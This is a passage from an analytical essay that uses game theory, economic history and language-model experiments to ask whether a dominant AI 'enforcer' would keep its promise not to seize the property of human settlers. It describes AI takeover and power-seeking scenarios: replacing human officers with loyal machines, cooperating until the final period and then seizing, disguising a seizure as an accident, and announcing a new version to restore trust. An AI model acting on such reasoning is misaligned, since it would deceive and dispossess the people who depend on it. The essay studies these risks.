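The enforcer might allow all this because others would then trust it with more, just as a borrower may want a harsher penalty for default so that lenders will lend more. According to *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, medieval rulers often gave foreign merchants the right to organise, hold courts and elect their own consuls. Catalan merchants' trade in Sicily expanded within months of their gaining privileges and the right to a consul there in 1286. An enforcer that wanted leavers to build within its reach might likewise help them set up a network it couldn't tap or switch off.

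This reasoning is persuasive only while the enforcer wants more investment. Once the mines exist, the enforcer would gain by taking the network down. The ruler of Tabriz similarly reversed himself. In 1344 he promised to compensate the Genoese and treat them well, and Genoa lifted its ban. When the traders came back, they were robbed again and many died.

### Captains who can desert together

A ruler's subordinates usually know more about his conduct than distant merchants do. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asks how an autocrat persuades his subordinates that he will reward them after he has won.

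In his model, a ruler controls an island that yields income R. Rivals arrive at random, an average of λ per year, and the ruler needs captains to fight each one. Between battles he can govern without them, so he is tempted to stop paying them. The consequences of cheating a captain depend on who finds out.

Myerson calls a ruler absolute if his captains can communicate only with him. When such a ruler cheats one captain, that captain deserts, but the others keep serving because they don't know that the army has shrunk. If the captains instead meet at a court, even one courtier's unexplained absence may warn the rest, and they all desert when the ruler cheats one of them. With what Myerson calls a weak court, the ruler still keeps the whole income until the next rival arrives and defeats him. With a strong court, the loss of confidence brings on a challenge at once, and he loses everything.

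In Myerson's example, R = 90, the discount rate is 5% a year, one rival arrives every five years on average, and each captain who fights bears a cost of 5. An absolute ruler can't credibly recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains each. That limit rises to about 16 with a weak court and 38 with a strong one.

In equilibrium each side has 30 captains. The ruler pays them 2.5 each, or 75 in total, and keeps 15, an income worth 100 to him over time. If he had only a weak court to fear, he could stop paying them and keep all 90 until the next rival came, which would be worth 360, so the captains would never have believed his promise to pay. Myerson concludes that a leader competing for power gains by giving his supporters the means to remove him.

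Myerson's model suggests that subordinates can't be relied on to restrain a ruler without rivals. Desertion matters in the model because a battle is coming. With a weak court, the share of his income that a ruler can credibly promise to his captains is always less than λ/(r + λ), where λ is the rate at which rivals arrive and r is the discount rate. If r is 5% a year, that limit is 80% with a rival every five years and 17% with one every hundred years. With no rivals, the limit is zero. A strong court would have to bring forward a challenger who could win, but if such a challenger existed, the ruler would have a rival.

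Meng concludes in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state and so strengthen potential challengers. An advisory council that oversees the enforcer but controls none of its power stations, weapons or computers would probably not restrain it.

### When machines replace the captains

Myerson assumes that a ruler needs his captains only in battle, but the enforcer might need its subordinates every day. A small change to his model shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are no rivals, the ruler owes his subordinates w per period, and if they leave he permanently loses a share d of his income. He then has reason to pay as long as

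w ≤ dR.

With R = 90 and w = 75, he pays only if their departure would cost him at least 83% of his income. If machines could do most of their work and d fell to 10%, he could credibly promise them at most 9.

Subordinates also protect people who are not at court. Somebody has to board the settlement, cut off its air or falsify the record of what happened there, and human officers might refuse, warn the victims or talk about it years later. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so that a small group could take power without many people's cooperation. They are mainly concerned with human leaders, but an AI enforcer with machines for officers would also lack this check.

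Whether AI subordinates could provide a new check depends on their objectives and whom they report to. Copies of the enforcer would know about every seizure but have no reason to object, because they would share the objectives that led to it. Systems with different objectives might object. But if each reports only to the enforcer, the enforcer is in the position of Myerson's absolute ruler. Unlike a king with his captains, it may also be able to retrain a system that complains.

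The enforcer's designers could try to build something like a strong court before it took power, perhaps by giving several independently trained systems control of different parts of the machinery and a shared record that none of them could alter. If those systems could jointly stop the enforcer, though, it would no longer be a single agency without rivals. This may be a good reason not to build a singleton, but it does not show that a singleton's staff would restrain it.

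### AI systems that fear being next

If several AI systems shared power, they might protect human property out of self-interest. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in 2009 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, comparing life among far more capable robots to retiring to a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who won't rob them. Hanson argued that people should care less about whether robots share their values than about whether robots obey the same laws as people. If the robots also used those laws to keep peace among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings.

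*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* explains why the robots might keep to it. Most people today could band together to rob some small group, such as retirees. This would be hard to organise, and once they had done it, the next robbery would be easier, so each participant would have more reason to fear becoming a victim. A group with friends throughout society would also hear of the plan early and could retaliate or propose a different victim.

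Suppose ten equally powerful AI systems each own property worth 90, and people own property worth 10. If the systems take people's property and share it equally, each gains 1. A chance of more than about 1.1% of losing its own property as a result would deter each system. If people owned 500, the chance would have to exceed 56%. Owning little therefore helps protect people here, although staying small did not protect leavers who relied only on their own refusal to deal.

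Guive Assadi develops the argument in *The case for AI property rights*, which proposes that AI systems should own property themselves. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's version, his doesn't depend on people having anything to offer in trade. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. They could change the law and would win a war, but he thinks they hold back mainly because the seizure would make everyone else's property less secure and hurt the economy. He points to Russia after 1918, where the Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned farm produce. By his account, industrial output fell by 80%.

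Daniel Filan pressed Assadi on this in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Filan said that robbing Alaskans would alarm other workers because Alaskans do useful work. But if people no longer produced anything, AI systems could rob only the useless, and useful systems would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that today's useful systems would expect newer ones to overtake them and would want to keep their savings afterward. Systems confident that they would never be overtaken might still refrain from robbing people, because weaker systems could respond with something like a general strike.

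Filan then suggested that the strongest systems could get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. An American state couldn't make more of its own citizens by conquering Alaska, so conquest might tempt AI systems more than it tempts states. Assadi thought the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own hardware, and that an efficient economy might always need some small, cheap models. Both men treated the question as open, and it seems hard to settle now.

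### Law that leaves people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AI systems would include people in their law. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens, and other people still trust him with their money. AI systems could similarly respect one another's property and take ours without contradiction, and they would all prefer this to pretending that much slower creatures owned most of the Earth.

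They add that AI systems may be able to inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to trust, or jointly build a new system that represents them all. People couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell an honest design from a dishonest one. Assadi thinks this overstates how well AI systems could cooperate. He says that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and that a jointly built system might contain a hidden flaw that one side planted.

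The disagreement depends largely on what one AI system would learn from watching another rob people. The robbery is worrying evidence if the observer can only guess at the other's intentions from past behaviour, but the observer learns little from it if it can check those intentions directly. Whether anyone could check an AI's promise in this way matters even more to the leavers, because they would have to do the checking themselves.

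It also matters how natural the line between people and AI systems looks. If everyone expects robbery to stop at that line, those on the safe side have little reason to fear it. Assadi's own history seems to me to support Yudkowsky and Soares on this point.

Andrew Jackson's government stripped the Cherokees and other tribes of their lands despite treaties with them. Other tribes became less willing to trust American offers, and costly wars followed. But Americans whom the law already protected still trusted one another's title deeds.

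### Whether a singleton can be sure it is alone

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one AI system quickly outgrows everything else, because no other agents would be left to learn from the robbery. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips, at 5–10%. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to say whether a single AI will come to dominate. The enforcer already dominates, so Assadi's argument can help the leavers only if the enforcer has more peers than it appears to.

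A singleton that spreads far enough might split into separate agents. A copy ten light years away has to wait twenty years for an answer to any question, so it must often act on its own judgement, and its aims may drift. If such copies began to compete, they would need rules to keep the peace, and each might hesitate to set a precedent by robbing the leavers. But the singleton would have good reason to prevent this drift, and rival copies could still agree on a law that didn't cover people.

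An enforcer that expects newer versions to replace it might also want to discourage the habit of robbing whoever has become obsolete. This motive applies only if it cares about its own survival or possessions, because an enforcer that cares only about its goals can build a successor that shares them and let it take over.

Other possible observers are much stranger. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that there may well be a "cosmic host" whose preferences or agreements amount to a set of norms. The host might include alien civilisations, or beings running our world as a simulation. Bostrom argues that people may have both moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that respects the host's norms. His advice is for the system's builders, but the enforcer could reason similarly about its own conduct.

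If p is the probability that observers exist and would punish a seizure, and L is what the punishment would cost the enforcer, the condition for restraint becomes

G ≤ pL + bδ/(1 − δ).

Suppose G is 100, the leavers provide no benefit, and the enforcer gets 1,000 per period from ruling. With δ = 0.9999, the enforcer's future is worth about 10 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all of it to observers is enough to protect the leavers. With δ = 0.95, the future is worth 19,000, and the chance has to be at least 1 in 190.

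Delay quickly weakens the threat of punishment for an impatient enforcer. If the enforcer would not meet the observers for 200 periods, the threatened loss falls from 19,000 to about 0.7 at δ = 0.95, and even certain punishment would not protect property worth 100. At δ = 0.9999, the same delay reduces the loss by only 2%.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows what such observers would want. Some might punish a broken promise because it shows how the enforcer treats anyone weaker than itself. Others might object to leaving useful metal with people who do little with it, and some might not care either way. If the enforcer thinks there is a 3 in 100,000 chance of observers who would punish a seizure, and a 2 in 100,000 chance of equally powerful ones who would punish restraint, only the 1 in 100,000 difference protects the leavers. Its designers could perhaps make it favor restraint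 by giving it reasons to expect other powers to value kept promises, but they would also be guessing what those powers want.

Aliens might never learn of a seizure if the enforcer destroyed the evidence, whereas simulators could presumably see everything. The enforcer might suspect that its own designers were the simulators, testing it in a simulation of the order it was meant to rule. A long, fruitless search for other civilisations should make it less worried about aliens, but simulators who preferred to stay hidden would be much harder to rule out.

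## When the end of the relationship can be foreseen

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the enforcer and the leavers could deal with each other for ever. If their dealings will end, the enforcer has less to lose by a seizure. How much less depends on the kind of end and on who can foresee it. The examples below keep G = 100 and b = 5, with a discount factor of δ = 0.99. With no foreseeable end, good relations are worth 495 to the enforcer, almost five times what a seizure would bring.

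### Three kinds of end

Suppose the relationship has a constant chance h of ending after each period, perhaps because the leavers might die out and their mines be lost with them. As before, this lowers the weight the enforcer gives to the next period, here to δ(1 − h). That weight must still be at least 0.952, so the enforcer's promise holds as long as h is no more than about 3.8%. At that rate the relationship lasts only 26 periods on average. But restraint doesn't weaken over time, because a relationship that has already lasted 200 periods will last, on average, as many more periods as a new one.

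A known last date is more dangerous. With n periods left, future good relations are worth bδ(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) to the enforcer, which is 102 when n is 23 and 98 when n is 22. So once 22 or fewer periods remain, the enforcer gains more by seizing at once than by keeping its promise to the end.

It would do even better to keep its promise until the last period and seize then. Each period it waits, it loses only 1% of the 100 and gains another 5. The leavers would see a perfect record until they lost everything.

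Benefits can also fade without ever stopping, like the ones Cole and Kehoe call transient. If b falls by 5% a period, the enforcer gets 4.75 next period, then 4.51, and so on. Together these benefits are worth only 79, less than the gain of 100. A constant benefit with a 5% chance of ending each period is also worth 79. If the benefit is constant but the mines might vanish at any time, the enforcer should seize them now. If the benefit is fading and the mines will still be there later, it should wait about 31 periods, until another period of good relations brings in less than the delay costs.

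| How the relationship ends | Value of later good relations | Best time to seize, if the leavers keep trusting |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 495 | Never |
| 1% chance each period | 246 | Never |
| 5% chance each period | 79 | At once |
| Known date, 50 periods away | 196 | In the last period |
| Known date, 22 periods away | 98 | In the last period |
| Benefits fall 5% each period | 79 | After about 31 periods |

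### Working back from the last period

The leavers can make the same calculation. If they know that the enforcer will seize their property in the last period, they will hide it or use it up before then, so the enforcer will seize it a period earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so trust fails from the start, as it did for lenders who knew which loan would be the last. Economists call this backward induction. When benefits fade, it starts from the period in which waiting stops being worthwhile, but when the chance of ending is constant, there is no period from which it can start.

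*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) shows how strange the conclusion can look. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 there. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. A price war in an early town might frighten off later rivals. The chain would earn 100 if every rival stayed out, but only 40 if it shared every town.

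In the last town, though, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. The last rival knows this and opens, whatever happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 rivals open and the chain earns 40.

The chain and the enforcer both need to impress a series of people who each deal with them once, though the chain wants a reputation for aggression and the enforcer wants one for restraint. In an earlier version of the paper (1974), Selten described a "disturbing disagreement" between this game-theoretic reasoning and plausible behaviour, and suggested that explaining what people do requires a theory of limited rationality.

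Robert Rosenthal replied in 1981 that a player should assign a probability to every later choice instead of assuming everyone will follow the theory. A price war costs the chain 2, and each rival it deters is worth an extra 3. With ten towns left, fighting pays if it makes each remaining rival about 7 percentage points less likely to open. Trockel (1986) considered the credibility of the chain's threats the crucial point in the debate that followed. A small doubt about whether a ruler is honest can also stop the unravelling.

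### What people do when they know the end

Experiments suggest that people learn to betray each other earlier, but slowly. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) combined data on 340 people from five earlier experiments with a new one. The new participants were New York University students who played 20 or 30 games, each against a randomly chosen partner. Some played four-round games and others eight-round games, and they always knew which. The temptation to defect was high for some and low for others.

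With eight rounds and a low temptation, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% as people gained experience, while last-round cooperation became rare. With four rounds and a high temptation, first-round cooperation fell to about 20%.

Most people settled on a plan of cooperating up to some round, unless their partner defected first, and defecting from then on. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect in round five is to defect in round four. In the longer game with the low temptation, the most common point of breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten games played, so people were working through backward induction one step at a time. Embrey and colleagues then simulated players who learned as their participants had. Some early cooperation remained after 1,000 games in the longer, low-temptation version, but in the other three versions it soon fell below 10%.

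A distant end seems to help cooperation mainly because there is more to gain before it arrives, rather than because people can't reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by designing two games in which cooperating was equally risky, one with eight rounds and the high temptation, the other with four rounds and the low one. In both, cooperating was worthwhile for a player who thought there was a chance of just over 40% that the partner would return it, assuming that partners either always defect or cooperate until someone else defects. First-round cooperation was about the same in both games, mostly between 40% and 60%. If the gains are the main reason, an AI system that can reason back through any number of steps need not be much less cooperative at the start than a person would be, though it could rehearse thousands of games before it first met a partner who was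 going to leave.

Those who leave may also foresee trouble. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they expected their partners to do. The participants' predictions were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently when the game had a fixed end.

Quick reactions can protect cooperation even when everyone knows when the relationship will end, because someone who defects gains very little if the partner can respond within a second. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), people could change their choice at any moment during a 60-second game, and both players typically cooperated about 90% of the time. Dividing the game into eight parts reduced cooperation by more than half.

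Reacting quickly helps leavers only if the enforcer can't take everything in one move. If it could take only 1% of their property before they hid the rest, a seizure would bring in 1 instead of 100, so it would be worthwhile only in the last period. This wouldn't work for a mine, which can't be hidden that quickly.

### What language models do

Researchers have run similar games with language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, held seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the models made almost 32,000 decisions. They told each model the chance that the game would end after any round. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 2 at once and risked losing 2 in every later round, so cooperation was sustainable only if there was at least a 50% chance of another round. The two more advanced models in the main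 tournaments cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini became more cooperative just when cooperation stopped being beneficial. Higher-scoring players received more copies in the next phase of a tournament, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third of five phases in the harshest tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences between the rates may mean little.

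*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models with people. Some games had a fixed number of rounds, and others had a chance of continuing, set to give the same average length. With the payoffs used, cooperation becomes sustainable when the chance of another round reaches about 54%. When that chance rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rose from 27% to 38%, but the models' average stayed at 38%.

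The wording of the instructions seems to have affected the models more. They cooperated 16% of the time when told that the game had one round and 33% of the time when told that the chance of a further round was zero, although both descriptions define the same game. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 37.5% with the first wording to 100% with the second.

Newer models also differ widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that a game would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, which is the plan with the highest payoff for an enforcer that knows when the relationship will end. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in earlier studies.

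Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that the model may not have applied backward induction. The most advanced models also played each fixed opponent only once per game. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to under 2% over successive versions, so one model's result does not reliably predict even its successor's.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent began taking more for itself in round nine and made the most profitable selfish move in the final round. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that giving agents information about each other's past conduct worked better when the chance of further rounds was lower, the opposite of what theory predicts. *The Memory Curse* (2026) used a 99% chance of another round and found that agents became less inclined to cooperate when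 they could recall more of the past.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) shows how easily such results can mislead. The models it tested cooperated about 90% of the time through all 15 rounds, and the paper's first version compared this with the prediction for players who know which round is last. A corrected version explains that nobody had told the models when the game would end, so the prediction didn't apply.

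These experiments are very weak evidence about a singleton. In the games, both players have the same powers, and a cheated player can retaliate in the next round. The models play for points, and the experimenter tells them how long the game is likely to last. A singleton would have to work out for itself when its dealings would end, and it could leave its partners with nothing. The experiments do show that some current systems will cooperate with a partner until the last round and then stop.

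### When trust can survive a known end

Backward induction depends on the last period having only one possible outcome. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proved that a game with a known end can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold them to, if the game is long enough and meets some further conditions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) notes that these include the conditions for the version of the theorem for games without an end. The important extra requirement is that the game, played once, has several equilibria with different payoffs for the players. The players can then reward good conduct with one equilibrium in the final periods and punish bad conduct with another.

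Suppose the enforcer and the leavers have to use the same navigation system, because two incompatible systems would cause collisions. Each side prefers its own design, and using the leavers' design lowers the enforcer's payoff by 5 each period. Each side does best by using the same design as the other, even in the last period. The leavers can therefore agree to use the enforcer's design unless the enforcer seizes something, and to insist on their own if it does.

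With 23 periods left, this threat is worth 102 and protects property worth 100. With ten left, it protects only 47, and in the last period it protects nothing. As the end approached, the leavers would have to reduce whatever the enforcer could take.

They would also have to carry out the threat. If the punishment hurt both sides, the two sides might agree to forget the seizure and carry on. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that when players can renegotiate like this, long games have either a single possible average result or a range of efficient ones, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The navigation threat is more credible because the leavers prefer their own design and have no reason to relent.

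The basic game between the enforcer and the leavers doesn't meet the extra requirement, because it has only one equilibrium when played once, in which the leavers hide what they can and the enforcer takes what it finds. A second equilibrium has to come from something else that the two sides do together, such as using a shared navigation system, but a singleton could probably impose its own.

Obedience might fit Benoit and Krishna's exception better. When everyone else obeys a ruler, a lone rebel is easily punished, so obeying is best. But the police can't punish everyone, so disobeying may be best if everyone else disobeys. Either pattern can sustain itself in a single period, and the ruler much prefers obedience, so its subjects could threaten mass disobedience even on the last day. However, an enforcer with enough machines to police everybody at once could punish a million rebels as easily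 as one, which would leave only the pattern of obedience. The exception therefore seems to require a ruler that still needs people's cooperation.

### Ends an AI enforcer might foresee

The relationship is most likely to end because people stop being useful to the enforcer. Once machines can do whatever the leavers did for it, b falls to zero and the restraint disappears, but the enforcer is still tempted by the mines.

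The 3.8% limit assumed that the end would take the mines away too. If the mines outlast the leavers' usefulness, the enforcer loses little by waiting to seize them, and would wait even if each period brought a 10% chance of a breakthrough that made people useless. If the chance were 1% and only the enforcer would know that the breakthrough had happened, the leavers would keep their property for 100 periods on average and then lose it without warning. Some might accept that risk for a life outside the order. If everyone knew the date in advance, trust would unravel long before then.

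The last community might also leave. The enforcer would then have no future leavers to reassure and, if nobody remained in its order, no subjects to alarm. The settlements that had already left might still trade with it, so some of b could survive, but all of their property would still be worth taking.

Leavers who travel far enough will eventually be safe, because the enforcer can't seize anything from them once they are beyond its reach, but their last days within reach are dangerous. If they announce their departure date, the enforcer knows when its last chance to seize will be. Keeping the date secret may not help, because the enforcer does best to seize now if it thinks there is more than a 3.8% chance each period that they will slip away. They would be safer leaving early, while they own little, or while people whose cooperation the enforcer values are still watching.

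Finally, settlers might claim every useful site. As long as free sites remain, an enforcer that wants another mine can build one. If building it would cost 60, seizing a mine saves the enforcer only 60, even if the mine is worth 100. Once there are no free sites, the seizure gains it the full 100. The enforcer also loses one reason for restraint, because new leavers have nowhere to go and it no longer needs to reassure them.

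The end of the relationship could be less threatening if it comes because the enforcer's purpose has ended. If the enforcer exists to prevent some catastrophe and the danger passes for good, it no longer needs reports from distant settlements, but it also has no reason to close their laboratories.

### An enforcer that sees no end

An AI system might run indefinitely and never know of a last period. Backward induction would then have no starting point, which would give the system an advantage over a human ruler who knows roughly how long he has left.

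Even a certain end might do little harm at first if it is very distant. Strictly, trust should still unravel from it, but at δ = 0.99, a gain of 100 that lies 1,000 periods away is worth only 0.004 now. Embrey and colleagues cite the economist Roy Radner's idea that players may be content to come close to the best possible payoff. Such players could cooperate for a long time before the end was near enough to matter.

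However, the relevant horizon is how long the enforcer will need people, which may be only 50 years even if it lasts for a million. Patience delays the seizure but doesn't remove the incentive for it. At δ = 0.9999 the enforcer would wait about 121 periods before seizing, instead of 31, which gives the leavers more time but also a longer record of good conduct that could mislead them. If b starts at 5 and falls by 5% a period, even an enforcer that didn't discount the future at all would value the remaining benefits at only 95, less than the 100 it could seize.

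The enforcer would also probably see the end coming before the leavers did. It would know how quickly its machines were improving and how often it still needed human help, while the leavers would have to guess from what it chose to buy from them. If it stopped buying something that only they had been able to supply, they would have good reason to move whatever they could out of its reach.

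## Doubt about whether the ruler is honest

Backward induction works only if everyone is certain that the ruler will cheat in the last period. If people think there is even a small chance that the ruler is honest, a selfish ruler can gain by acting honestly.

Economists worked out the mathematics in three papers in 1982. Kreps and Wilson returned to Selten's chain of shops in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied richer versions of the same problem in a companion paper. In the third, all four explained cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

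In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals suspect that the chain might enjoy price wars. Suppose they put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000, and each opens a shop only if it thinks a price war is less than 50% likely. Of Selten's 20 rivals, the first 11 now stay away. Even a chain that dislikes price wars would fight the early ones, because giving in would show every later rival that it was weak. Such a chain can expect to earn 73 in all, up from 40.

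### The last ten periods

The same reasoning applies to trust. Suppose that in each period a new group of leavers can build a mine. If the ruler leaves the mine alone, each side gains 1. If the ruler seizes it, the leavers lose 1 and the ruler gains 2. If the leavers don't build, neither side gains anything. They therefore build if they think the chance of honest treatment is at least one half. Everyone knows which period is the last, and the leavers initially believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the ruler is honest.

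In the last period a selfish ruler seizes whatever it can, so the leavers build only if they think the ruler is at least 50% likely to be honest. One period earlier, 25% is enough. If a selfish ruler would keep its promise a third of the time then, the overall chance that the promise is kept is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2, so the leavers can build. Half of that chance comes from the honest type, so if the ruler does keep its promise, the probability that it is honest rises to 50%, and the last group can build too.

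Each earlier period halves the belief that the leavers need. With ten periods left they need only (1/2)¹⁰, which is about 0.00098, just under 1 in 1,000. Before then, a selfish ruler always keeps its promise. After that it starts to gamble:

| Periods left | Leavers' belief that the ruler is honest, if it has never cheated | Chance that a selfish ruler keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 100% |
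| 11 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

With nine or fewer periods left, the leavers also waver, building about half the time in equilibrium, because even odds give them no clear reason to build or to hold back. Once one group holds back, every later group does too, since the end is nearer and the ruler has had no chance to improve its reputation. A selfish ruler eventually seizes a mine about two-thirds of the time.

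The figure of ten periods depends only a little on the size of the doubt, but heavily on how much the leavers have to lose. If they gave the ruler only a one in a million chance of being honest, the doubt would stop protecting them 20 periods before the end. If they gave the ruler a 1 in 1,000 chance but needed a 90% chance of honest treatment before they built, it would stop protecting them 66 periods before the end. If they needed 99%, it would stop 688 periods before the end. People risking their homes probably need much better than even odds.

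The ruler must also be patient. Kreps and Wilson find that a chain that discounts the future too heavily gives in to the first rival that opens. Similarly, a ruler whose discount factor δ is below one half would seize the first mine.

The promise may therefore fail when the leavers have the most to lose. In the example, the ruler can take only the newest mine, but real mines accumulate. After 490 periods of good conduct, the leavers might have filled a region with them. A selfish ruler that could take them all at once would have even more reason to wait. Leavers might still build a mine with 50 periods left if it would pay for itself in 20, but they couldn't count on leaving it to their grandchildren.

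### What people have to be unsure about

Even weaker doubt can be enough. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the point that reputation can still work when every rival knows the chain is weak, as long as they aren't sure that the others know it. Each then expects the chain to fight to impress the others. In the same way, leavers who had all privately concluded that the enforcer was selfish might still be safe for a while, because it would want to keep the good opinion of anyone who hadn't.

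But the result depends on which types of enforcer people imagine. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an economist could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and said that game theory can't help with that choice. If people thought the enforcer might enjoy crushing disobedience, and the enforcer wanted fewer people to leave, then by the same mathematics it would have a reason to rob the first settlements.

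Kreps and Wilson find that when both sides have a reputation to protect, they may keep up a fight that harms both, each waiting for the other to give in. The leavers might try this by flooding their mines whenever the enforcer approached. People who deal with the enforcer only once have little reason to accept losses to build such a reputation, though a lasting federation of settlements might have reason to.

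Doubt about the ruler's honesty also can't make a worthless relationship valuable. In *Models of Sovereign Debt*, Cole and Kehoe (1997) add an honest type to their model of a government that can save with Swiss bankers. The game lasts a known number of periods, and an honest government suffers a large loss of utility if it breaks a contract. As the number of periods grows and the initial chance that the government is honest shrinks towards zero, initial borrowing also shrinks to zero, because a selfish government that can finance its own project has no reason to imitate an honest one.

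The result changes if the government would also lose its workers by defaulting. With one worker at a wage of 1, as in the earlier example, a doubt of 1 in 1,000 would support lending until about 20 periods before the end. Doubt about the enforcer's honesty can therefore help when the end is known, but not when the enforcer needs nothing from anyone.

### Reputations that fade

Doubt about whether a ruler is honest matters even when the relationship has no last period. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm earns 2 a period if customers trust it and 1 if they don't, and a patient firm could end up with any average in between. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that a small chance that the firm is an honest type rules out the worst of these outcomes.

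Suppose customers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the firm is an honest type, which always works hard, and they trust it only if they expect hard work with a probability of at least one half. Each time the firm works hard when they didn't trust it to, the probability they assign to the honest type more than doubles. A firm that always works hard therefore faces at most nine periods of distrust before that probability passes one half. Even if it earns nothing in those periods, its average payoff is at least 2δ⁹, or 1.83 when δ = 0.99. The firm can always choose this strategy, so its average payoff is at least this high in every equilibrium.

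This argument holds only if customers can see how much effort the firm makes even when they don't trust it. But leavers who distrust the enforcer may build nothing, and then it can't show that it would leave what they build alone. A few pioneers with little to lose might have to build first.

Reputations are harder to keep when people can't see clearly what a ruler does. Suppose a mine falls silent in 10% of periods under an honest enforcer, because of accidents, and in 40% under a dishonest one. If the leavers are 50% sure the enforcer is honest, one silent mine cuts their confidence to 20%. If they are 99.9% sure, it falls only to 99.6%. An enforcer that everyone trusts can therefore take a mine and blame an accident without losing much trust.

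Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a selfish player cannot keep such a reputation forever. If it always behaved well, people would learn nothing from what they saw and would stop reacting to it. It would then have no reason to behave well. So it has to cheat sometimes, and people eventually learn from the evidence that it is selfish.

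This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Levine's later result that doubt about a patient player's type guarantees it a high payoff even when others see its conduct imperfectly. Cripps and colleagues explain that the guarantee concerns the average payoff calculated at the start. A patient ruler can do well by that measure because exposure may come very late, but the delay doesn't help people who leave after the exposure.

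Even after everybody knows that the ruler is selfish, the value of future dealings may still exceed G, which would be enough to restrain the ruler. Cripps and colleagues also note that a reputation can last if others see every action perfectly, because a single breach then reveals the ruler's type. This gives the leavers another reason to want seizures to be unmistakable.

### Reputations that come back

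Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last in models where something keeps renewing people's doubt about a player's type. Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, model a government that switches at random between a type that can't default and an opportunistic type that can. Lenders can't see which type is in charge. The opportunistic type borrows just as the other type would and reveals itself only when it defaults, which it does at random times.

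After a government defaults, each period without another default improves its reputation, so it can borrow more and at a lower interest rate. This continues until what Amador and Phelan call a graduation date, after which further good conduct makes no difference.

A simpler example shows why there is a ceiling. Suppose an honest ruler has a 5% chance of turning selfish in each period, a selfish one has a 2% chance of turning honest, and a selfish ruler seizes something in 20% of periods. After a seizure, the leavers think there is a 2% chance that the ruler is now honest. It takes 13 periods without a seizure to raise that above 50%, and no clean record, however long, can raise it above about 77%.

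An AI enforcer could change type, from selfish to honest or the reverse, when somebody retrains it or when it replaces itself with a new version. After a seizure, this might help it regain the trust of the people who left, since a new version need not share the old one's faults. But they would need evidence of a real change, because a selfish enforcer could announce a replacement after every seizure. A good record would also be less reliable evidence of how a new version will behave.

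### Lending in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory on people. In each of eight rounds, one player decided whether to lend, and if that player lent, another decided whether to repay. Borrowers usually earned more by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave each borrower a small, known chance of having payoffs that favored repaying. According to the theory, even a borrower who would rather keep the money should repay in the early rounds and then default more and more often.

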